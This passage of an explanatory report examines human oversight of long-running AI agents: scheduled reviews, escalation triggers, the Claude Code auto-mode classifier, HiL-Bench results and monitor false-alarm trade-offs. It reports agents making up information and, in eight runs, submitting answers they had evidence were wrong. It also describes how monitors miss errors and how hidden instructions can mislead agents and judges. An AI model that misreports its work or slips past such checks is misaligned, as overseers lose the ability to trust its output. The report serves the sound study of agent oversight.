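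For example, a junior that succeeds 60% of the time starts with odds of success of 1.5 to 1. If the first signal is twice as common in failures as in successes, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1, or a 43% chance of success. A second signal of the same kind lowers the chance to 27%, though neither signal needs to be alarming by itself.

Let b be the current belief, q the chance that the senior gets the answer right, h the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong answer and s the cost of each further step by the junior. With n steps left, handing over costs h + (1 − q)·L, and letting the junior finish costs n·s + (1 − b)·L. Handing over is cheaper when:

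b < q − h/L + n·s/L

At the last step, n is zero and the formula is the threshold rule for a helper who is sometimes wrong, except that b is now the chance that the whole answer is right. A hundred small risks can therefore trigger escalation together, even if each is too small to do so alone.

This formula compares handing over now with never handing over, and leaves out the option of working one more step, seeing another signal and deciding then. Shaikh's full stopping rule includes that option by working backwards from the last step, where only two choices remain, much as Zhou and colleagues did to place checkpoints. At each step, the junior hands over if the expected loss from doing so is lower than the loss from one more step plus the lowest expected loss afterwards. The rule is still a threshold on the belief, but the threshold changes during the run.

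Shaikh simulated 40,000 questions, each with 40 steps. A wrong answer cost 1, a handover 0.15 and a step 0.002.

| Policy | Handed over | Correct | Computing cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior only | 0% | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Senior only | 100% | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Simple formula | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Full stopping rule | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The simple formula led to 62% of the questions being handed over at the first step, because the junior started at 0.60, below the threshold of 0.83. Under the full rule, handovers came later because each extra step added little cost and brought new evidence. Its threshold stayed below 0.1 until the last step, where it jumped to 0.75. A single fixed threshold, tuned in advance, did almost as well, with 95.8% correct at the same cost. The combined system seems to beat the senior working alone, but Shaikh attributes this to the simulation's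 assumption that the senior does equally well on easy and hard questions.

Waiting for more evidence does little harm when the junior is only writing text that the senior can throw away, but an agent converting a billing archive does more damage with each wrong step. When Shaikh raised the penalty for each step tenfold, the threshold rose to about 1 for the first half of the run, which means handing over immediately.

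The simulation also shows how the method fails. When Shaikh made 30% of failing runs give off the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of questions handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the system was making more errors. Errors that show no sign of doubt would have the same effect on any trigger that relies on such signs.

In a check with real models, Shaikh had a small coding model hand over to one about five times its size on 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of them alone and the large one 80.9%. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the system handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7%. Waiting until the small model had finished before deciding took over 40% more generated text to reach the same accuracy, counting words from both models equally. Early in the run, the belief was little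 better than chance at telling successes from failures. By the end, it ranked a random success above a random failure about 76% of the time. The check used one pair of models, short tasks and a fixed threshold, so it doesn't test the full stopping rule or a run that lasts for hours.

### Handing over during longer tasks

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation on tasks that are closer to a long run. The tasks come from OSWorld, a standard set in which agents operate a desktop computer. A small model starts each task, and Claude Opus 5 can take over. Before the task starts and after every action, LEASH judges risk by measuring whether the small model's internal activations are closer to those from its past failures or its past successes. The first action that scores above a threshold causes a handover.

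Setting that threshold raises the 100-step problem again, because false alarms also accumulate over a run. If 1% of ordinary actions scored above it at random, about 63% of ordinary 100-step runs would trigger a handover. LEASH therefore uses the highest score from each past run and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of runs would exceed it. A team can decide how many escalations it can handle and set the threshold accordingly. LEASH doesn't add up evidence across actions as Shaikh's method does, so a run with many slightly worrying steps could still continue without triggering a handover.

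With one of the four small models, LEASH completed 73.7% of tasks at $0.41 each. On their own, the small model completed 37.4% and Opus 5 completed 72.9% at $0.51 each. Handing the same share of tasks to Opus 5 at random gave a completion rate of 61.7%. Some of LEASH's advantage over random handover came from having the small model monitor Opus 5 after the handover. When the small model's uncertainty was high, Opus 5 had to reconsider its next action. Without this monitoring, LEASH completed 67.9% of tasks.

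The signal after each action was weak. For the two small models that Wang, Oh and colleagues report, it ranked a failing step above a successful one only 58% and 61% of the time. But it still helped LEASH choose when to hand over. On the tasks it escalated most often, LEASH completed 64.6%, compared with 60.4% when the researchers shuffled the timing of the handovers.

Both systems hand over to a stronger model, so their results don't carry over directly to a person. Opus 5 is always available and finishes the task once it takes over, while a person usually answers one question and gives the work back. In the run with 73.7% success, LEASH escalated 64% of tasks, which would defeat the purpose if each one went to an engineer. A person's time also costs more, and in Shaikh's formula a higher handover cost lowers the threshold, so the agent would ask less often and let more errors through.

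Correctly predicting that the agent will fail also doesn't mean that help will work. In Shaikh's check, the large model failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed. A person may know things that neither model does, such as the customer's pricing terms, but neither experiment measured that.

### How people supervise Claude Code

The best evidence on escalation to people comes from ordinary use. In early 2026, Anthropic compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without their approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

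Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The figures fit that account, but they fit others too. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users may not have changed the setting yet. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions are probably those who trusted the agent most to begin with. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because users can test it before release.

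Many interruptions had nothing to do with errors. Some were caused by slowness, 7% came from users who had received enough help to continue alone, and another 7% came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude also stopped to offer choices and to ask for clarification or access, and in 21% of cases it stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Supporters of escalation would hope to see both changes, but Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. The fall in interventions doesn't show how many errors people missed, or whether each remaining intervention took more work.

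Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to ask, so an agent that asked at random could produce a similar pattern. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare the steps where Claude asked with the steps where it needed help.

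## The case for combining the two

Scheduled reviews and triggers miss different problems, as the rounding rule and the missing currencies showed in the billing job. Many designers therefore use both, and choose which actions must wait for a person based on the consequences of a mistake. The agent goes ahead if a mistake would be small or easy to undo, and someone may look at the result later, but it stops and asks first if a mistake would be large or permanent.

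### Reversible and irreversible steps

A review after a reversible step can do nearly as much good as a review before it. If the agent writes a bad conversion rule, a team with a copy from before the change can restore it and lose only the work done since. One later review can also cover dozens of such steps. An irreversible step, such as emailing the invoices, needs review beforehand.

Whether a step is reversible depends on the circumstances as well as the kind of action. A command that returns a project to its last saved version is harmless if the agent has saved everything, but otherwise destroys work. A fixed list of dangerous commands can't distinguish these cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a remedy in which the program that judges such a command first receives the project's current status, including any unsaved changes.

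An action that is reversible at first can also become irreversible. The team can easily correct the rounding rule until the invoices go out. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that a change may be hard to undo once it triggers an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. Similarly, an administrator can withdraw access that an agent granted by mistake, but can't take back files that someone copied in the meantime.

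A step can therefore wait for a later review only if the team saved a copy beforehand, keeps it until the review, and lets nobody outside act on the result until then. Teams can easily overlook the need to keep the copy, which was also the weak point in the supercomputer example.

Restoring files may not be enough after a long task. An agent might change a database, a settings file and a customer record for a single purpose, and restoring only one of them leaves the three inconsistent. In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which bundle related actions so that a person can reverse them together. They also make whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing the agent's changes, because halting the agent does not undo them.

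### A combined design for the billing job

Before starting, the agent proposes a plan, which the engineer reviews for five minutes. If the plan mentions rounding prices, she can remove that step before any code depends on it. IMDA suggests that people edit a plan at this point, since simply approving or rejecting it may be less productive. She also requires the agent to get approval before it sends anything to customers, switches the live billing system to the new records, or deletes the old database. The agent can take other steps without asking, and the system saves a copy after each stage.

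At the first milestone review, at minute 60, the engineer looks for errors that wouldn't trigger an alert. She compares twenty converted invoices with the originals, including some from customers with unusual pricing. She finds the rounded prices and sends the agent back to a copy from just before it wrote the rule, which discards 20 minutes of its work. Once she approves a corrected sample, the team keeps that version to return to if something else goes wrong.

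Between reviews, the run stops if tests fail repeatedly, the run exceeds its budget or a monitor raises an alert. The agent also asks the engineer when it can't settle a question that affects many invoices. It asks about the missing currencies, for example, and she answers in two minutes. Since she now has the task in mind and the right files open, she could also review the latest work and postpone the next milestone review.

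That review takes place before the agent converts the full archive. The final review comes after the conversion but before the switch to the new records, when the team can still correct mistakes without any customer noticing. The engineer approves the switch only after she has compared the totals under the old and new systems and read the list of questions and alerts. She waits to delete the old database until the new one has produced a month of correct invoices, so that the team can return to the old one if necessary.

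The engineer spends 40 minutes on a three-hour job: five for the plan, ten for each of the three reviews, two for the question and one for each of the three approvals.

### How many errors escape both

Suppose that a team's runs contain 100 consequential errors. Triggers catch 60 of them, and review catches half of the remaining 40, so 20 escape. If t is the share that triggers catch and r is the share of the rest that review catches, the share that escapes is:

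(1 − t) × (1 − r) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

"Catch" here means that someone corrects the error in time, which is a stricter standard than coverage.

The result holds only if r is the reviewers' success rate on errors that the triggers miss. A team that tests its reviewers on all kinds of errors measures a different rate, which will be too high if reviewers mostly notice the same obvious errors as the triggers. In every row below, reviewers working alone would catch 50 of the 100 errors.

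| Caught by review, of the 60 that triggers catch | Caught by review, of the 40 that triggers miss | Errors that escape both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 42 | 8 | 32 |
| 50 | 0 | 40 |

Success rates of 60% and 50% are thus compatible with anywhere from 0 to 40 escapes per 100 errors. If escalation used alone would catch a share t of all errors, review used alone would catch a share R, and both would catch a share b, the share that escapes is 1 − t − R + b. For fixed t and R, escapes therefore rise by the same amount as the overlap, b.

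Checks often miss the same errors because they rely on the same information. If the written requirements for the billing job never mention fractions of a cent, neither the tests nor a monitor will check for them, and a reviewer from another team may see nothing wrong with whole cents. Adding reviewers who read the same requirements won't help, but someone from sales who knows the customers' pricing terms might find the error at once.

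In a study by Anthropic, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that an automated classifier had missed, which suggests that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Those people were answering permission prompts, so the figures don't show how much a milestone review would overlap with escalation triggers.

Two language models can share a weakness too. In their survey of agent security, Wang and colleagues note that an attacker who can mislead an agent with hidden instructions may be able to do the same to a model that judges the agent. One remedy is to give the judge different information than the agent sees, as Anthropic does in Claude Code.

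### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode sends only some actions to a classifier for review. According to Anthropic, the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can inspect those edits with version control, software that keeps a history of changes. An edit such as the rounding rule would therefore never reach the classifier.

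The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere. It first gives a quick yes or no, erring on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides, which removes most false alarms.

It checks for more than twenty kinds of harmful action by default, such as destroying data, disabling logs or sending private information to an outside service. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

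Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. So the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a command, and instructions hidden in a web page never reach it. A separate filter scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text. An attack has to get past that filter and then make the agent issue a command that looks legitimate to the classifier.

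Withholding information from the classifier also limits what it can check. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job without naming it, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. It may also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, nobody can give that approval, so Claude Code ends the process instead. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4%. At that rate, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty blocks by chance, so the limits should mostly stop agents that keep attempting actions the classifier blocks.

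Teams can add their own approval gates. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that forbid an action or require the user's permission apply before the classifier does. The billing team could use a rule that requires permission to delete the old database.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, as it already was in Claude Code on several subscription plans. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

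Auto mode doesn't schedule reviews of the work during a run, so teams have to arrange their own. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, research agents work overnight in auto mode, and people review the finished code changes in the morning. A silent error in the first hour can therefore affect the rest of the night's work.

### Other ways to sort actions

Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI launched in early 2025, asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences and refused some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, it used a "watch mode" that required the user to actively supervise it, according to Bengio and colleagues, citing OpenAI's system card. Watch mode suits a short visit to an inbox, but a user whose agent sorted email for three hours would have to watch it throughout. OpenAI's newer agents may follow different rules.

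*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services' guidance for companies that build agents, recommends three tiers of oversight based on an action's impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead. Medium-risk actions go ahead with a notice to the operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The middle tier resembles management by exception in the cockpit. It protects against mistakes only if the operator reads the notice while the action is still reversible.

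The software between the agent and its tools enforces these tiers, so the agent doesn't decide which one applies. AWS also recommends a time limit on approvals so that an agent doesn't wait indefinitely. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to a second person or the system falls back on a safe default.

Dayos, a business-software company in one of IMDA's case studies, combines tiers with scheduled review. It scored each type of IT support request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer examines a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

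The case study gives no error rates for the tiers. The first tier also includes access requests, which Dayos classes as fully reversible. But if the agent grants access to the wrong person, two weeks is long enough for that person to use it.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, combines gates with triggers for individual actions. A user can permanently approve a type of shell command for a project, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command fits the approved pattern and looks suspicious. For example, a command that once fetched documentation might now also write an unexpected file. Unlike auto mode, CodeBuddy also asks by default before it edits files, even though edits are reversible, but one approval lasts for the whole session.

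### What EU law and Singapore's guidance require

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, sets out the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. The rule covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and an agent that converts billing records would probably not be one. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand and monitor them, notice anomalies, override or reverse their output, and halt them in a safe state, for example with a stop button.

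The article requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't specify a review interval or a trigger for escalation. A company could try to comply by using scheduled reviews, escalation or both. A stop button alone would hardly be enough for an agent that runs for hours, because someone has to know when to press it.

Article 14 requires a fixed human checkpoint for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

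Singapore's framework comes closer to recommending a combined design. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, presents it as guidance for organisations in its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA says that organisations should require human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and that users may add limits, such as a maximum purchase price. Unusual behaviour includes choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, which nobody could schedule a checkpoint for in advance.

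The framework also recommends automated alerts, along with regular audits of how often people reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. If nobody can reach the supervisor, the system should refuse the action by default. The framework leaves each organisation to decide how often to hold reviews and how sensitive to make the alerts.

### Cost and responsibility

Good triggers reduce the need for scheduled review, which helps answer the objection that every layer of a combined design adds work. The engineer in the billing job, for example, spends 40 minutes on a task she handed over to save time. If triggers catch 60% of errors as they occur, only 40% are left for reviews to find, and the best interval under the square-root formula rises from 77 steps to about 122. The total time spent on reviews and the rework they lead to falls from 1.55 to 0.98 seconds per step. For the billing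 job, the interval rises from 60 minutes to 95, so one review halfway through could replace two.

Those savings have to outweigh the time spent on false alarms and on answering the agent's questions. They also shrink if the triggers mostly catch errors the agent would have fixed itself, because that leaves just as many consequential errors for the reviews to find.

The objection that shared responsibility makes people less careful is harder to answer. An engineer who knows that the tests passed and the classifier raised no alarm may read less carefully, and the people who set the triggers may make them less sensitive because an engineer will review the work anyway. Suppose triggers then catch 40% of errors instead of 60%, and review catches 10% of the rest instead of 50%. Of 100 errors, 54 would escape, compared with 50 under careful review alone.

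Responsibility can also be split between companies. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides the duty to counter over-reliance on AI between providers and the organisations that use their systems. The provider of a coding agent might assume that customers review the agent's work, while a customer assumes that the provider's classifier makes close review unnecessary.

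Defenders of layered designs reply that each stop should have a named owner who knows which errors to look for. In the billing job, the engineer who reviews the sample would be responsible for prices, whatever the test results. AWS recommends recording who made each decision, when and why. This record makes it harder for people to assume that someone else checked, although it can't prove that the approver read the sample closely.

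## Does the agent or its monitor notice that something is wrong?

Exception-based escalation covers only what its triggers detect. The engineer in the billing job can answer a question about missing currencies in two minutes, but only if the agent notices the gap and decides to ask. If the agent assumes the amounts are in dollars and carries on, she never finds out that the currencies were missing.

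It is hard to tell from ordinary use how often an agent fails to ask a question it should have asked, because nobody records the missed questions. Researchers have therefore built tasks in which they know what information is missing.

### Gaps planted in a task

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for training them, built *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* from 300 tasks, half of them changes to real software and half questions to answer from a database. Leading models could already solve most of these tasks. The researchers then removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each, which made 1,131 gaps. About 42% of the gaps are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One database task, for example, asks about "quick pit stops" without defining how short a quick stop is. Guessing rarely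 works, because the researchers kept a task only if models that couldn't ask for the missing information passed it at most 5% of the time.

The agent has a tool for asking a person, whose part a language model plays. If a question targets one of the gaps, the tool returns the missing fact. Otherwise it replies that the question is irrelevant. The researchers measure recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that hit a gap. They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

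Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. If a task has five gaps and the agent finds four of them with 50 questions, its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8% and its score is 14.5%.

In the results below, an agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps found | Questions that hit a gap |
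|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
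| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the best model, 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks.

In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agents did badly even though their instructions mentioned a knowledgeable human collaborator and told them to ask about anything they couldn't resolve themselves. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps.

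The fall in pass rates makes the agents look worse at noticing gaps than they are, because an agent must resolve every gap in a task to pass. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts is about 36%, close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on database tasks. The same calculation for software tasks gives about 7%, compared with an actual 9.4%. The share of gaps found is a better measure of coverage. By that measure, the best of these agents brought about three-fifths of the gaps to a person on database tasks and about a third on software tasks.

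Trinh and colleagues suggest that software is harder because models know so many common programming patterns. An agent that lacks a requirement can fill it in with something that looks like normal practice, whereas a missing business definition in an unfamiliar database is more obvious. The wrong rounding rule in the billing job looks like normal practice because most programs round prices to whole cents.

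### Gaps that appear only once work begins

In database tasks tested by Trinh and colleagues, agents mostly had to see the data before they could tell that a value or a definition was missing. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the written tasks and a tool for asking questions, but no access to the databases, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since both conflicting statements often appeared in the written task. Asking all the questions at the start would make escalation much easier to manage, because a person could answer them together and leave, but in this test it would have missed most of the gaps.

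The billing agent likewise doesn't learn that thousands of invoices have no currency until it reads them, so it can't ask about them when the engineer reviews the plan for approval before the first step. She may still spot problems in the plan from her own knowledge.

An agent that has looked at the data can ask a lot before it starts building. *FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 49 tasks drawn from real customer projects, each of which had taken engineers more than a month. The agents had up to 12 hours per run and were told to collect missing information from a simulated customer before implementing anything. GPT-6 Astra's questions covered about 84% of the requirements that the original request had left out. Only about 37% of its questions matched any of those requirements, so the customer also had to deal with many questions that didn't.

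This counts as a scheduled stop for questions, after the agent has explored and before it commits to a solution. The billing team could add one after the agent has read the old records. It wouldn't replace later triggers, because some gaps appear only when the agent tries to use what it has built. Good questions also didn't guarantee good work. The best system averaged 0.55 on a scale where the engineers' accepted solution scored 1, and even the systems that Li and colleagues gave complete information averaged below 1.

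### Noticing a problem and doing something about it

An agent can recognise that something is wrong and still not ask. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs, and they seldom detected that anything was missing, so being able to ask made little difference. Claude Opus 4.6 recorded its doubts more often. Among the runs where Claude had a tool for asking, the classifier found 20 failed database tasks in which Claude had pursued the wrong goal or made up information. In 8 of those, Claude had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway.

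Eight runs are too few to estimate a rate, but this kind of failure is easier to repair than a silent error, because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can stop the run when the agent writes that the task is impossible. If the agent were confidently wrong, the monitor would find nothing in the reasoning to act on.

The product around the model also affects whether an agent acts on its doubts. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents, which have their own tools for asking the user questions. The agents rarely used these tools, in some cases because the product discouraged questions once implementation had begun. When the researchers added a second tool for asking and detailed instructions on when to use it, the pass rate of OpenAI's Codex rose from 7% to 53%, while that of Claude Code rose only from 3% to 15%.

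Codex and Claude Code responded to different instructions. Warning Codex that it would fail unless it asked questions raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded more when the researchers removed a clause that let it skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer. A team can't assume that instructions tuned for one agent will work on another, or will keep working after an update.

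Tests that only ask a model what it would do can miss this problem. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), ten models judged proposed actions, such as permanently deleting a file, and chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The models then received the same situations as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask less often when they had to do the task, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

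Part of that drop may be harmless. The models didn't see the proposed action in the second test, so they could choose a milder one that needed no permission, such as moving the file to the trash. But the size of the drop for some models is a reason to distrust any estimate of escalation from a questionnaire. Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed how often one model chose to act, by up to 52.5 percentage points.

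When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that settled each case, they followed it almost perfectly. Teams can benefit from this by writing rules for the cases they already know about. A rule to ask whenever an invoice lacks a currency takes much less judgement to follow than an instruction to ask when in doubt. But someone has to foresee a problem to write a rule for it, and exception-based escalation is most useful for problems nobody foresaw.

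### How sure is sure enough

Under the threshold rule, an agent asks when its chance of being right is too low. This requires a sensible threshold and an accurate estimate of that chance. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured both in eight models from four families. Each model predicted a decision that a person had made, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking or a lender approved a loan. The model then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human.

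To measure the threshold, the researchers told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind, varied that accuracy, and recorded how often the model escalated. The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which a model escalates half the time. For GPT-5-mini it was 53%, so the model acted on predictions little better than a coin toss. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, it was 91%. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so readily that its fitted threshold was above 100%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones. A company that switches to a cheaper model could therefore see its escalations rise or fall sharply without changing any instructions.

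The researchers then withheld the accuracy figure and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 (66%) of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but for individual types of case they ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Such a model would escalate many cases needlessly in one part of a job and miss errors in another.

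Prompting helped most when the model had both a reason to be careful and room to think. The researchers scored each decision against the best policy when a wrong action carries four times the penalty of an escalation.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the relative costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

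The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy figure, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost every decision correctly, including on a set of film preferences left out of the training. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. Still without the figure, that share fell to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as an escalation. The model had learned to apply the threshold rule but not to estimate its own chance of being right.

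An agent three hours into a job has no such figure. The experiment also tested only single yes-or-no decisions, so the models couldn't investigate further, and an early mistake couldn't affect later choices. The results show that models differ widely in how readily they escalate, so a team should measure this before relying on it. But they can't predict how many errors an agent would escalate during a long run. Shaikh's method adds up signs of doubt over a run, but he leaves open whether the signals from current models are calibrated well enough to produce the gains in his simulation.

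### Teaching an agent to ask

Supporters of escalation can reply that asking is a skill that developers have only recently begun to train. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 HiL-Bench tasks using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it earned up to one more point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had found.

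On 30 tasks kept out of training, the model found more of the gaps, asked more relevant questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, since tricks specific to databases would not have helped it with software.

The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes a similar result with images. When blocks hid the object in a picture, the average accuracy of 22 models fell from 98.3% to 8.2%, because they almost never asked anyone to move the blocks. Two small models trained to ask only when they couldn't answer outperformed all 22 on the full test, though they still got fewer than 40% right. Some models without this training seemed to ask for help but would just as readily choose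 a nonsensical request, such as rewinding a video when the task was to interpret a sketch. A model that asks more questions therefore doesn't necessarily get better at noticing when it lacks information.

The reward also determines when a question is worth a person's time. In a task with four gaps, a question that hits one earns 0.3 points at once and another 0.25 at the end. A question that hits none loses only 0.1, so asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of hitting a gap is above about 15%. That threshold is reasonable for teaching a model that hardly ever asks, but an engineer supervising ten agents might want a much higher one. A developer could raise it by increasing the penalty, but the model would probably then ask fewer questions and leave more gaps unresolved.

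Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. When they had to ask, GPT-5.5 passed 29% of all tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27%. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed scores of 79.7 for Meta's Muse Wonder, 66.9 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra. These scores are unlabeled, but those listed for earlier models matched their pass rates. Meta claims in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that the model asks for clarification when needed and checks in before important actions.

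If 79.7 is a pass rate, Muse Wonder must find roughly 80% of the gaps, assuming three independent attempts and about four gaps per task. It must find more if it tends to pass the same tasks on every attempt. The 2026 paper's finding that no leading model recovers more than a fraction of its full-information performance would then be out of date. But Scale Labs doesn't report Ask-F1 for the three leaders, so their scores don't show how many unnecessary questions a person would have to answer. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so a developer can also train a model on similar ones.

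Every gap in HiL-Bench also has a definite answer that the simulated person knows. The rounding rule is different because the agent has made a wrong assumption without realizing it needs more information, and the assumption causes no difficulty later in the run. Training on planted gaps may teach an agent to question more of its assumptions, but nobody has shown that this works for such errors in runs that last for hours.

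### Why rare errors produce so many false alarms

A separate monitor doesn't depend on the agent's doubts, but because most steps are fine, most of its alerts can be false alarms. Suppose an agent makes one bad step in 1,000, and a monitor flags 90% of bad steps and 1% of good ones. Over 100,000 steps, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 bad steps but also flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so the team gets about 11 false alarms for each real problem.

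If the agent improves and the monitor stays the same, a larger share of the alarms are false. When the agent makes one bad step in 10,000, the team gets about 111 false alarms for each real one.

The monitor in this example would also interrupt people about as often as a schedule does. With one error per 1,000 steps, a one-minute review and ten seconds to redo a step, the square-root formula gives a review every 110 steps, or about 910 reviews per 100,000 steps, compared with 1,089 alerts. An alert has the advantage of pointing to a particular step soon after the error, but escalation saves people's attention only if false alarms are rare enough.

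A team can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more errors. The table shows how the two might trade off for the same monitor. It assumes the monitor gives each step a suspicion score and that the scores of good and bad steps follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Good steps flagged | Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms per 100,000 steps | False alarms per error caught |
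|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98 | 4,995 | 51 |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 0.01% | 46 | 10 | 0.2 |

Going from 1% to 0.1% removes about 900 false alarms and lets 20 more errors through. The change is worthwhile if a missed error does less harm than about 45 false alarms. That is probably true for a coding job whose mistakes will come up in a later review. If an error could send wrong invoices to thousands of customers, the team may prefer the extra alarms. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other. Reducing both requires a monitor that distinguishes good steps from bad ones more reliably.

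Real monitors may be much worse at telling bad steps from good ones than the monitor in the example. Given a random bad step and a random good one, the example monitor would score the bad step higher more than 99% of the time. The signal that LEASH reads after each action scored the bad step higher only about 60% of the time.

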